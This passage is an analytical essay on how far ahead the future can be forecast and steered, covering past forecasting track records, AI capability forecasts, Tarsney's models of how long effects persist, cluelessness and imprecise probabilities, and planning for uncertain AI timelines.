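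Many old forecasts have problems that no scoring method can fix. Muehlhauser found that most had no probabilities attached and that many were too vague to judge. One prediction from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. It is also hard to tell whether a correct prediction was difficult, and a forecaster can build a good record from easy ones, such as that vacuum cleaners will still exist.

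Mullins also found forecasts whose terms had gone out of use. Several concerned the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which no longer existed by the date being forecast. Others predicted gross national product, which governments had largely replaced with GDP. The researchers could find substitutes for most of these terms, because only a few decades had passed and the new terms were close to the old ones. Finding substitutes may be much harder for a forecast of American GDP in 2150.

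### Predicting machines and predicting societies

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers and suggested that people might carry two-way pocket phones, but they also expected human hibernation lasting months or years.

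Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though their data didn't explain why. Perhaps computing has followed unusually steady trends. If so, AI may be one of the easier fields to forecast, at least when the forecasts are only about what machines can do.

Kahn and Wiener did worse at predicting how people would live with computers. They sketched a leisure-oriented America with a four-day week, 13 weeks of holiday and about 1,100 working hours a year. American workers averaged about 1,800 hours in 2000, because employers and workers didn't turn the extra output into nearly that much free time. Kahn and Wiener also projected that the Soviet Union would still exist in 2000.

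Nobody seems to have scored the book's social forecasts as carefully as its list of innovations, so we can't infer a success rate from two conspicuous misses. Mullins offers a rough check across many documents, though without a category for institutions. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%, the lowest rate of any subject. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did badly overall, so the method may explain part of the gap. Population forecasts did slightly better than technology forecasts, at 41%, presumably because most of the people who would be alive in 20 years had already been born.

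This evidence is thin, but it fits Heilbroner's view that forecasters can use technology to predict workplaces better than politics. It also suggests that even workplaces are hard to predict. Someone in 1967 who knew exactly how good computers would be in 2000 might still have expected the four-day week.

### The recent record on AI

Forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could become superhuman by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. The quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of its other predictions were on track. If that pace had continued, events set for the end of 2027 would have happened around mid-2029. The group has since moved its own forecast dates earlier again.

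In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The median forecast was 2030 among the specialists and 2035 among the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, years earlier than either median forecast.

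Both results support only limited conclusions. Errors about AI tend to occur together, because one unexpected improvement in training can raise scores on a dozen tests at once. A forecaster who got all 12 wrong may have made only one mistake. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. All these forecasts concern what AI can do, so they don't test whether the same people can predict how courts or parliaments will respond.

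### From decades to centuries

An error of a few years about when advanced AI arrives matters little to a forecast for 2150, unless it also leads to an error about who is ahead when arrangements become locked in. More generally, poor short-range forecasts don't prove that long-range ones must fail. Treisman found it easier to predict how economic development affects democracy over long periods than over short ones. A recession or a coup can hide the effect for a few years, but such events partly cancel out over decades.

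Good short-range forecasts don't guarantee good long-range ones either. The border forecasters' score fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25 years. If their advantage over guessing kept shrinking at the same rate, they would score about 0.54 at 125 years, barely better than chance. The same calculation for the nuclear specialists gives 0.92, which would mean they could rank countries almost perfectly for the early twenty-second century. That is hard to believe, especially since some of the countries may no longer exist by then. We cannot tell from the data which rate of decline, if either, would apply to the institutions of 2150.

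Things that change slowly over a few decades may still change a lot over a century. In the 25-year study, 9 of the 40 borders or territories changed, so someone who predicted no change every time would have been right in 77% of cases. If the rate of change stayed the same for 125 years, that person would be right in only 27%. Forecasters were as accurate as they were over 25 years partly because most things hadn't had time to change.

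Tarsney knew of no data set that could show how accurate forecasts are more than a century ahead, and none seems to exist now. For such a forecast to be checked today, it would have to date from 1926 or earlier, when hardly anyone wrote down probabilities for political events.

In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* published a list of predictions for the next hundred years. The magazine predicted that people would telegraph photographs over any distance, which they now do, and that Nicaragua would ask to join the United States, which it hasn't. But people remember the list partly because of its successes, and it gave no probabilities. Researchers could collect and score thousands of forgotten predictions from the same period, though vagueness would make them hard to judge, as it did with more recent forecasts.

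Some longer forecasts have not yet reached their end dates. In 1997 Tetlock's group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2097. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average of 40%, and the others gave 42%. The specialists' forecasts about the first 25 years were more accurate, which might justify giving their estimate for the century more weight, but the two averages are so close that this would make little difference.

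### Could AI forecast further ahead?

AI systems have become much better at short-range forecasting. In a three-month tournament in 2023 with 843 participants, GPT-4 did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Two years later, an AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in a contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting website.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on a regular test called ForecastBench. The test uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. On a straight-line extrapolation, AI would match the superforecasters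 in about November 2026.

Reaching that level wouldn't show that AI can forecast centuries ahead. Developers can train a model on thousands of questions that resolve within weeks and change it when it does badly, but they can't learn from a question about 2150 until it resolves. People have the same problem, but for AI it removes the main advantage it has in learning to forecast, which is the amount of practice it can get.

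Researchers could test long-range forecasting by training a model only on texts written before, say, 1900 and asking it about the following century. They could repeat the test with different starting dates. But they would choose the questions knowing what had happened, and would be tempted to ask about things that turned out to matter. They would also have only one history to test against, so a model might predict the twentieth century well because its developers had adjusted it until it did, and then fail on the twenty-first.

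*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes another substitute for feedback that the Institute tried in its 2022 tournament, which was to pay bonuses to people who persuaded others and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The organisers wanted to find out whether these skills are early signs of reliable long-range judgement. They will need decades of results to know, since some of the questions run to 2050. Until then, such payments could reward people for making the same mistake as everyone else.

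AI could help more easily with consistency, which can be checked without knowing what will happen. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it 41% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate on nuclear questions, came closest to the correct arithmetic. A computer can do that arithmetic for any number of years, but the forecast still needs an assumption about whether the risk will stay the same. That assumption may be the hardest part of the forecast when AI is changing the world.

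## Whether effects on the far future last, and whether their direction can be known

Whether a risk stays constant matters for actions as well as forecasts. Suppose a country passes a law this year that protects digital minds. If there is a 1% chance each later year that something cancels the law's effect, the law has about a 29% chance of still making a difference in 2150, but only a 0.004% chance in a thousand years. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the figures are 99% and 90%. Someone who wants to improve the far future needs some idea of this rate. They also need to know whether the law would do good or harm over that time, which may be harder.

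### What a lasting improvement needs

Tarsney looks at attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on four factors:

- **Importance:** the better state has to be a good deal better than the alternative.
- **Tractability:** people have to be able to make the better state more likely.
- **Persistence:** once the world is in the better state, it has to tend to stay there.
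- **Complement persistence:** without the action, the world would have stayed in the worse state.

How long a reform's effect lasts depends partly on complement persistence, meaning how long things would have stayed as they were without the reform. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and Switzerland did so in national elections only in 1971. New Zealand's reform has lasted more than 130 years, but the difference between the two countries lasted 78, because Switzerland caught up. Similarly, a campaign that wins a reform 20 years sooner than it would otherwise have happened makes a 20-year difference, even if the reform lasts forever.

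Tarsney calls anything that ends such a difference an exogenous nullifying event, where "exogenous" means that the event is equally likely whether or not anyone takes the action. A negative event puts the world in the worse state and a positive one puts it in the better state, whatever people did earlier. If the aim is to prevent human extinction, a later catastrophe that kills everyone would be a negative event, and the arrival of another civilisation in the place humans had left empty would be a positive one.

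In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill guesses that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. If whoever replaced us would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. So even extinction, the usual example of a permanent effect, might make less lasting difference than people assume.

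### If humanity stays on Earth

Tarsney imagines a charity with $1 million to spend. It could buy vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it could fund research on preventing pandemics that might end civilisation. He ignores the research's effects over the next thousand years and asks whether its later effects alone would be worth more than the supplements.

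In his steady-state model, humanity never settles other star systems and its civilisation stays the same size. The expected value of the research is

EV = p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is how much the research raises the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and vₑ is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth. The nullifying rate, r, is the expected number of nullifying events a year. Time t starts a thousand years from now, and T is 500 million years, roughly how long it may be before the Sun makes the Earth too hot. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has nullified the difference by time t, so the integral adds up future years, giving less weight to later ones. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, and the value is close to p × vₑ / r.

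Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to the research. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He takes a year of civilisation to be worth 6 billion years of healthy life, or 600,000 times as much as the supplements. The research is therefore the better choice only if r is below p times 600,000, which is about 0.000000012 a year. At that rate, a difference would last 83 million years on average. Tarsney considers this requirement very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner.

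But the result depends heavily on p. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies that $1 million buys a reduction of at least one in ten million. With that value of p, the research would be better at any r below about 0.06, so its effects would need to last only about 17 years beyond the first thousand. People who disagree about whether the research is worthwhile may therefore disagree almost entirely about how much $1 million can achieve, rather than how long its effects last.

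### If humanity settles other stars

In Tarsney's cubic-growth model, people begin to settle other star systems a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The formula gains a term for the settled stars:

EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s(t − tₗ))] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The speed of settlement is s, and tₗ is the time when settlement begins, which he sets to zero. The function n gives the number of stars within a given distance of the Earth, and vₛ is the value of a year of civilisation around one star. He assumes that an average star supports 300 million people. T is now 100 trillion years, about when the last stars will burn out, but this hardly affects the comparison.

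The model gets its name from n. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, so settlers who have travelled for twice as long have reached about eight times as many stars. This continues for 1.3 million years, until they have settled the whole Milky Way. Growth then slows in the emptier space beyond. Because growth is so fast, a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth about ten thousand times as much. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the supplements.

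| Nullifying rate per year | Average time until a nullifying event | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The research becomes the better choice when the annual rate r falls below about 0.000135. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be lower, but isn't sure.

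*Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a critical reply to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quotes his objection that humanity can't survive a million years if each century brings a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction. The arithmetic is right, since the chance of surviving 10,000 such centuries is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But that risk is about 0.0001 a year, just below Tarsney's threshold. At that rate the research is still worth 3.3 times as much as the supplements, and almost all of its value comes within about 100,000 years. Schwitzgebel's figure therefore counts against planning for the next million years, but not against planning for the next 50,000.

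Both models assume that r is constant. In *Summary*, a short guide to Tarsney's paper, Thornley points out that this assumption is compatible with the popular idea that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period, because the models start only after a thousand years, when the danger may have passed.

Tarsney uses extinction as his example partly because it is easy to quantify. He thinks r may be much higher for attempts to reform institutions or change values, since later generations can undo a reform or carry it out themselves. His more encouraging results may therefore not apply to attempts to shape the constitutions of the far future.

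### Small chances of very long effects

Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities can give a surprising answer. As an illustration, suppose a reform makes a difference that lasts until the first nullifying event. With a known rate r, it lasts 1/r years on average. Now suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.001 and a 1% chance that it is 0.000001. The expected duration is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

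About 91% of the expected duration comes from the 1% chance that r is very low. Yet the difference is more likely than not to disappear within about 700 years. The expected duration is also very sensitive to possibilities that most people would ignore. Moving 0.1% of the probability to a rate of one in 100 million per year would add about 100,000 years.

Tarsney's results work in much the same way. He gives humanity at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, if it does, gives r at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as 0.000001. He thinks lower probabilities would be overconfident. Multiplying these minimums gives a one-in-a-million chance that both things happen. If they do, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the supplements, so this possibility alone makes it worth 47 times as much overall. But a reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of some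 of his more extravagant assumptions, such as settlers who harness nearly all of a star's energy, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Many people distrust decisions that depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Philosophers call this way of deciding fanaticism. Someone who reasons this way could spend their whole life on projects that almost certainly achieve nothing, and anyone could persuade them to change course by describing a still larger benefit. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by how much probability one would have to ignore, at both the best and the worst extremes, to change the decision. For the research grant, he thinks this probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic assumptions, and 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones.

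But it isn't safe to ignore every small probability either. The chance of dying in a car crash on a single short trip is well below one in a million, and people are still right to wear seat belts. There is no widely accepted rule for which small chances to ignore. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we simply maximise expected value, but may otherwise depend on how we treat small chances.

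The problem barely affects a forecast about 2150. In the illustration, the reform has an 88.3% chance of still making a difference in 2150 if r is known to be 0.001. Including the 1% chance that r is much lower raises this to 88.5%. The unlikely case dominates the expected duration because it accounts for most of the chance that the reform still makes a difference after the first few thousand years.

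### How AI could shorten most effects and lengthen a few

AI could raise or lower the nullifying rate. An AI-enforced constitution or a similar form of lock-in would lower it, because later people could not undo what earlier people had done. Rapid change would raise it. If AI compressed a century of technological and political change into each decade, and reforms survived as much change as before, they would last a tenth as long.

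Advanced AI could cause upheaval that ends a reform's effects sooner, or lock-in that makes them last longer. Some invented numbers show how these two possibilities combine. Suppose that without advanced AI, the difference a reform makes would have a 0.5% chance of ending each year, so it would last 200 years on average. With advanced AI, suppose there is a 90% chance that upheaval raises the annual rate to 2%, and a 10% chance that lock-in lowers it to 0.001%.

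| | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duration | 200 years | About 10,000 years |
| Chance of lasting until 2150 | 54% | 18% |

AI makes the reform's effect last 50 times longer in expectation, but it also makes the reform much less likely to matter in 2150. Someone who cares about the next million years could therefore disagree with someone who cares about the next century about whether the reform is worth the effort, even if both have the same evidence about AI.

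Timing also matters, because lock-in can preserve a reform only if the reform is still in force when lock-in happens. Whatever gets locked in also cancels the effects of the rivals it defeated. If upheaval lasted 30 years and each reform had a 2% chance of being undone each year, about 55% of the reforms made at the start would survive to the end. After that, they would last only if whoever held power wanted to keep them.

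Upheaval could also lead to lock-in, if rulers respond to dangers such as cheap biological weapons with permanent surveillance. This makes the nullifying rate even harder to estimate, because a period when it is very high could cause it to become very low afterward.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even if an effect lasts for a million years, we still have to know whether it is good. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we hardly ever know this. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman. The act seems good, but the woman turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

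Lenman's argument applies to ordinary actions, as *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an MIT ethics course, explains. Many actions, both important and trivial, affect who will be born. If a driver stops to let someone cross the road, the people in the cars behind get home slightly later, and some of them may conceive a different child. That child's own actions affect who else is born, and so on for as long as there are people. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman used this argument against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

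The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that other plausible moral theories have the same problem, because they also give consequences some weight. She divides cases of cluelessness into two kinds. In a simple case, there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour one option. Stopping for a pedestrian might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but driving on is just as likely to do so. Under the principle of indifference, we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out in expectation, so the driver can decide by considering the pedestrian.

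In a complex case, we have good reasons to expect large effects in either direction and no clear way to weigh those reasons. For example, if a charity saves children from malaria, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population might produce more scientists but also more pollution. These effects could be much larger than the benefit to the children, and they may not cancel out.

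Most plans for shaping institutions through AI look like complex cases. Suppose several countries are considering a treaty under which their military AIs would permanently enforce today's borders. The treaty might prevent terrible wars, but it might also trap people in countries they would have good reason to leave, or protect a dictator from the neighbours who would have overthrown him. We can't call these considerations symmetrical just because we don't know how they compare.

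*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The distinction does seem to be one of degree. A driver who stops for pedestrians may encourage a habit, which could have systematic effects. Still, it is much easier to believe that the effects cancel out for a driver than for a treaty.

### When one probability isn't enough

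Suppose the treaty would be worth 100 units if it helps in the long run, and −100 if it harms. If q is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100

A forecaster who thinks the evidence supports q = 0.6 calculates an expected value of +20 and should support the treaty. If the evidence is too poor to support any single number, the forecaster can say only that q is between, for example, 0.4 and 0.7, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The expected value then ranges from −20 to +40.

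In 2021 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examined what a rule called maximality implies when probabilities are imprecise. The rule permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If rejecting the treaty is worth zero, rejection is better at q = 0.4 and the treaty is better at q = 0.7, so the rule permits both.

If the treaty also brought a certain benefit of 5 units, its expected value would run from −15 to +45, and rejecting it would still be permissible. The certain benefit would have to exceed 20 before the rule required anyone to support the treaty. Imprecision therefore differs from a tie. If q were exactly 0.5, the treaty's expected value would be zero, and the rule would require support for it if it also brought a certain benefit of even 1 unit.

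Mogensen argued that if we accept *maximality*, care about all the long-run effects of our actions, and are this uncertain about them, we can't conclude that giving to a highly effective malaria charity is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity does much more foreseeable good, but the range of its unforeseeable effects is far wider than that difference.

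*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that if we know nothing about how good the far future will be, we should consider good and bad futures equally likely and give the whole far future an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives it saves in the near term, and the preprint finds that this makes it less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Under this approach, people can still choose between charities by their foreseeable effects.

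It matters, then, whether we have no evidence about the far future or conflicting evidence. The preprint's case for no evidence rests partly on Tetlock's early pessimism about expert forecasts, which his own data only partly support. The preprint also allows for a milder form of ignorance, in which we know something about the far future but should adjust our decisions for how little we know. For AI treaties and constitutions, we have many relevant but conflicting arguments, so a probability range like 0.4 to 0.7 describes our position better than a single probability of 0.5.

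### Possibilities that nobody has considered

A forecaster who gives the range from 0.4 to 0.7 still assumes they have considered everything that could make the treaty good or bad. Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a series of essays on the subject in 2025, argues that nobody has. He thinks we have never conceived of many of the possible outcomes that matter most, or can describe them only very roughly.

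Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. This person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. They probably wouldn't have tried to bring about the scientific revolution sooner, because they had no idea that science could change the world so much. Even if they had thought very carefully about their options, they could have missed the most important one.

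We can't assume that unimagined benefits and harms are equally likely and therefore cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, so the ones they miss may not balance. This is another complex case, because the evidence we have about unforeseen effects conflicts. In the 1920s the chemist Thomas Midgley helped to develop leaded petrol and the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer, which suggests that we should expect unpleasant surprises. But the physicists who built the first laser in 1960 didn't foresee benefits such as barcode scanners and most laser eye surgery.

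We could instead add a catch-all category, as a forecaster might when reserving 10% for forms of government that nobody has described. A forecaster only has to give that category a probability, but a planner also has to say how good or bad it would be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen decides the treaty's value, and that the treaty's expected value in that case could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. Its overall expected value then ranges from −118 to +136, so what we know about the treaty hardly matters.

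Still, the result depends on allowing unforeseen effects to be ten times as large as foreseen ones. This is reasonable for the next million years but less so for 2150, because small surprises have less time to grow into large ones. DiGiovanni's argument also doesn't show that short-term plans are hopeless, since someone who wants to feed a hungry person tonight can ignore nearly all the possibilities nobody has conceived of.

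### Schwitzgebel's advice not to guess

Schwitzgebel (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, where he argues that we can't justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence more than a billion years from now.

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is that the universe may last forever, in which case an action might have infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects. These have no definite total, so the calculation fails even if one assigns such a universe only a small probability. A longtermist can avoid this by ignoring effects after some very late date, but must then concede that some effects are too distant to count. Schwitzgebel asks why the limit shouldn't come much sooner.

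He also invents arguments for terrible policies and supports them with plausible-looking numbers. In one example, humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and damage the planet in the process. A year of life on Earth is worth 100 units with humans, 1 unit with only other species such as dolphins, and half a unit after a human-made catastrophe. The next billion years would then be worth about a billion units if people peacefully stopped having children now, but only about 501 million if they carried on until the catastrophe.

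Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is an argument for nuclear war. Suppose a war now has a 5% chance of ending humanity, but frightens any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel doesn't want anyone to act on these arguments, but he thinks they are no less plausible than the usual longtermist ones, and that we choose between them mainly by which ones please us.

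The nuclear example isn't very convincing, because it depends on people remembering a lesson for 10,000 years. The horror of the First World War didn't prevent another world war 21 years later. So we can sometimes tell that one story is worse than another. But it's harder to show that a story is good enough to act on, and we can't test any of them.

Longtermists at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute replied that one can make such estimates humbly and discount them heavily. In the blog post *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), Schwitzgebel answers that it is better not to make them at all, because they take effort that people could spend on something more useful and they add errors, much as consulting a horoscope would. Even if a horoscope had slight predictive value, someone who took the trouble to read it would probably give it too much weight. He also suspects that the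 habit of making such estimates might make people worse thinkers in other ways, for instance by giving them more room to rationalise what they already want.

His advice is sensible when the estimates are as poor as horoscopes. But someone who refuses to guess still has to act, and in practice treats the distant effects of every option as equal. That is also an assumption about the far future, though it lets people choose based on nearer effects. Under Mogensen's argument, distant effects that we can't weigh may leave us with no reason to prefer either option, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks we can ignore those effects and give to the malaria charity.

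He also praises longtermists' practical suggestions for the next several hundred years. His argument concerns the billion-year future, so it has little bearing on whether we can plan for 2150 or 2300.

### The case for using precise probabilities

Some philosophers think the trouble comes from using ranges, and that a rational person should always have a single probability. Adam Elga gave a well-known argument for this in 2010. To adapt it to the treaty, suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. On the first, you win $14 if the treaty does harm and lose $11 if it helps. On the second, you win $14 if it helps and lose $11 if it does harm. Taking both guarantees you $3. But if your probability runs from 0.4 to 0.7, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range, so maximality permits you to refuse both and miss the guaranteed $3. Someone with a single probability,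 whatever it was, would accept at least one of the bets.

Defenders of ranges can reply that if you know both bets are coming, you should evaluate them together, and together they are clearly worth taking. That seems right, but it complicates the rule, because you have to consider whole plans instead of single choices.

The main difficulty with precise probabilities is practical. Taking the middle of the range, 0.55, gives the treaty an expected value of +10, while a colleague who settles on 0.48 gets −4. If neither person can explain why their number is better, the confident recommendation rests on an arbitrary choice. Requiring a precise probability ensures that the calculation produces an answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

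Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers a more promising reply to Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we can't trace the consequences of each action. For example, suppose an action has a million independent effects of equal size, and each has a 50.1% chance of being good. Nobody could detect such a small advantage in any one effect. But on average there would be 2,000 more good effects than bad, and the chance that the good effects outnumber the bad would be about 98%.

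This is a good reason to trust general habits such as honesty, which people have tried in many situations, but it helps less in judging an untried AI-enforced treaty. If each effect had a 49.9% chance of being good instead, the same arithmetic would make the treaty almost certainly harmful. The effects of locking in a treaty probably aren't independent either, since a single flaw in it could affect everything that followed.

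### What sceptics can say about AI takeover

Many people who doubt that we can steer the far future make an exception for extinction. They think that the effects of nearly everything else we do will fade, but that a universe with people in it is better than an empty one. They often want to prevent an AI takeover for the same reason. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that this position is inconsistent.

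MacAskill argues that an AI takeover probably wouldn't leave the universe empty, because even if AI killed everyone, it would probably go on to build its own civilisation. A sceptic who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run therefore has to think that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. But the sceptic claimed that nobody can judge which of two civilisations would be better. If we can compare a human future with an AI one, MacAskill sees no strong reason why we couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

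This parity argument works against anyone who relies on the general principle that nobody can predict how good a future civilisation will be. They have to give up either that principle or the long-run case against AI takeover. There are at least three consistent ways to respond.

A sceptic about the long-run case can still oppose AI takeover because of what it would do to people alive today. If a takeover would kill all eight billion of us, cutting its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving as many people with vitamin A supplements, at $3,000 a life, would cost $24 million, so the sceptic should fund any measure that achieves the cut for less. Todd's estimate for extinction risk in general implies that the cut would cost about $10 million, so work to prevent a takeover might well be worthwhile even if the far future counts for nothing. On Tarsney's much more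 cautious estimate, that work would be far less cost-effective than the supplements.

Another response is to claim better evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one than that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance. Suppose a sceptic puts the first probability between 0.6 and 0.95 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. If the stakes are again 100 units either way, preventing an AI takeover has an expected value between +20 and +90, and preventing Chinese dominance has one between −40 and +40. The sceptic can then consistently oppose the takeover and have no view about the two countries. To justify the different ranges, they might say that people in both countries share needs and feelings that an AI might lack, and that an AI civilisation might contain no experiences at all.

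MacAskill expects this reply and accepts that human futures might resemble one another more than they resemble AI ones, but he thinks they could still differ enormously in value. Both claims can be true, but answering the sceptic also requires evidence about which human future would be better. The sceptic's confidence about AI needs support too. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would have good lives, or what goals they would have after a takeover, so a range of 0.6 to 0.95 may be too narrow.

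Finally, a sceptic might accept that we can tell which country's dominance would be better for the next century, but expect the difference to fade as governments change, while an AI that had seized power might keep it indefinitely. This is consistent as long as the nullifying rate is higher for human governments than for an AI that had seized power. If AI lets a dominant country lock in its institutions, the rate could be just as low, and the sceptic would have to explain why a lasting human government is harder to judge than a lasting AI one.

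## How to plan when the forecast is only partly constrained

People make decisions that will affect 2150 even though they can't predict what it will be like. Suppose a government wants its citizens to have a secure income for the next hundred years but doesn't know whether AI will soon do nearly all paid work. It could commit to a plan for one AI trajectory, or divide its money among plans for several. It could also set up arrangements that later governments can easily revise, or plan only for the next few years and correct its mistakes as it notices them.

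### When flexibility pays

Plan A gives every citizen an equal stake in the country's capital, which they can't sell. It works very well if AI advances quickly and soon replaces most workers, but does little for people who still live on wages. Plan B spends the same money on training and wage-based pensions, so it works well if AI advances slowly and fails if wages disappear. Plan C combines the two, and parliament has to revise the mix every five years. The table scores each plan out of ten, using invented numbers.

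| Plan | If AI is fast | If AI is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A: stake in capital | 10 | 0 |
| B: training and pensions | 0 | 10 |
| C: revisable mix | 7 | 7 |
| C, if fast AI removes the chance to revise | 2 | 7 |

If p is the chance of fast AI, the expected score is 10p for plan A, 10(1 − p) for plan B and 7 for plan C. So plan A is best when p is above 70%, plan B when it is below 30%, and plan C in between.

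This assumes that parliament can still revise plan C if AI is fast. But fast AI might make a few companies so powerful that parliament can no longer tax them by the first review. Plan C would then score only 2 under fast AI, and its expected score would fall to 7 − 5p. Plan B beats that whenever p is below 60%, and plan A beats it whenever p is above about 47%, so plan C is never the best choice. It comes closest at even odds, where its expected score is 4.5 and plans A and B each have an expected score of 5.

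With these numbers, plan C is not the best choice at any probability p unless it scores more than 3 under fast AI. A planner who likes flexible institutions may therefore learn more by asking whether those institutions would stay flexible under fast AI than by estimating p more precisely.

Betting on one trajectory makes sense when the evidence for it is strong, or when a half-sized version of a plan would achieve almost nothing. But a wrong bet can do harm. Toby Ord cites American controls on exports of advanced chips, which the White House designed with an early arrival of powerful AI in mind. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it catch up.

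### Spreading effort over several trajectories

If the government split its money equally between plans A and B, and results rose in proportion to spending, it would score 5 under either trajectory. On average, that is never better than putting everything into the plan with the higher expected score. Splitting the money works when the first part spent on a plan does the most good. If the score rises with the square root of spending, half the money produces 71% of the result, and an equal split scores about 7.1 under both trajectories, with no review needed. At a 60% chance of fast AI, the best split puts about 69% of the money into plan A. Its expected score is 7.2, compared with 6 for putting everything into plan A.

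Ord makes a similar argument about when "transformative AI" will arrive in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. By this term he loosely means AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He warns governments against choosing whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting until the date is clear, when only the crudest responses will be left. He argues that they should put more effort into early-arrival scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them.

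Ord thinks people who already work on AI risks may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. He estimates about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, roughly the time a new book needs to have an effect. Even if AI arriving that soon would make the book useless, the book would keep about 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk.

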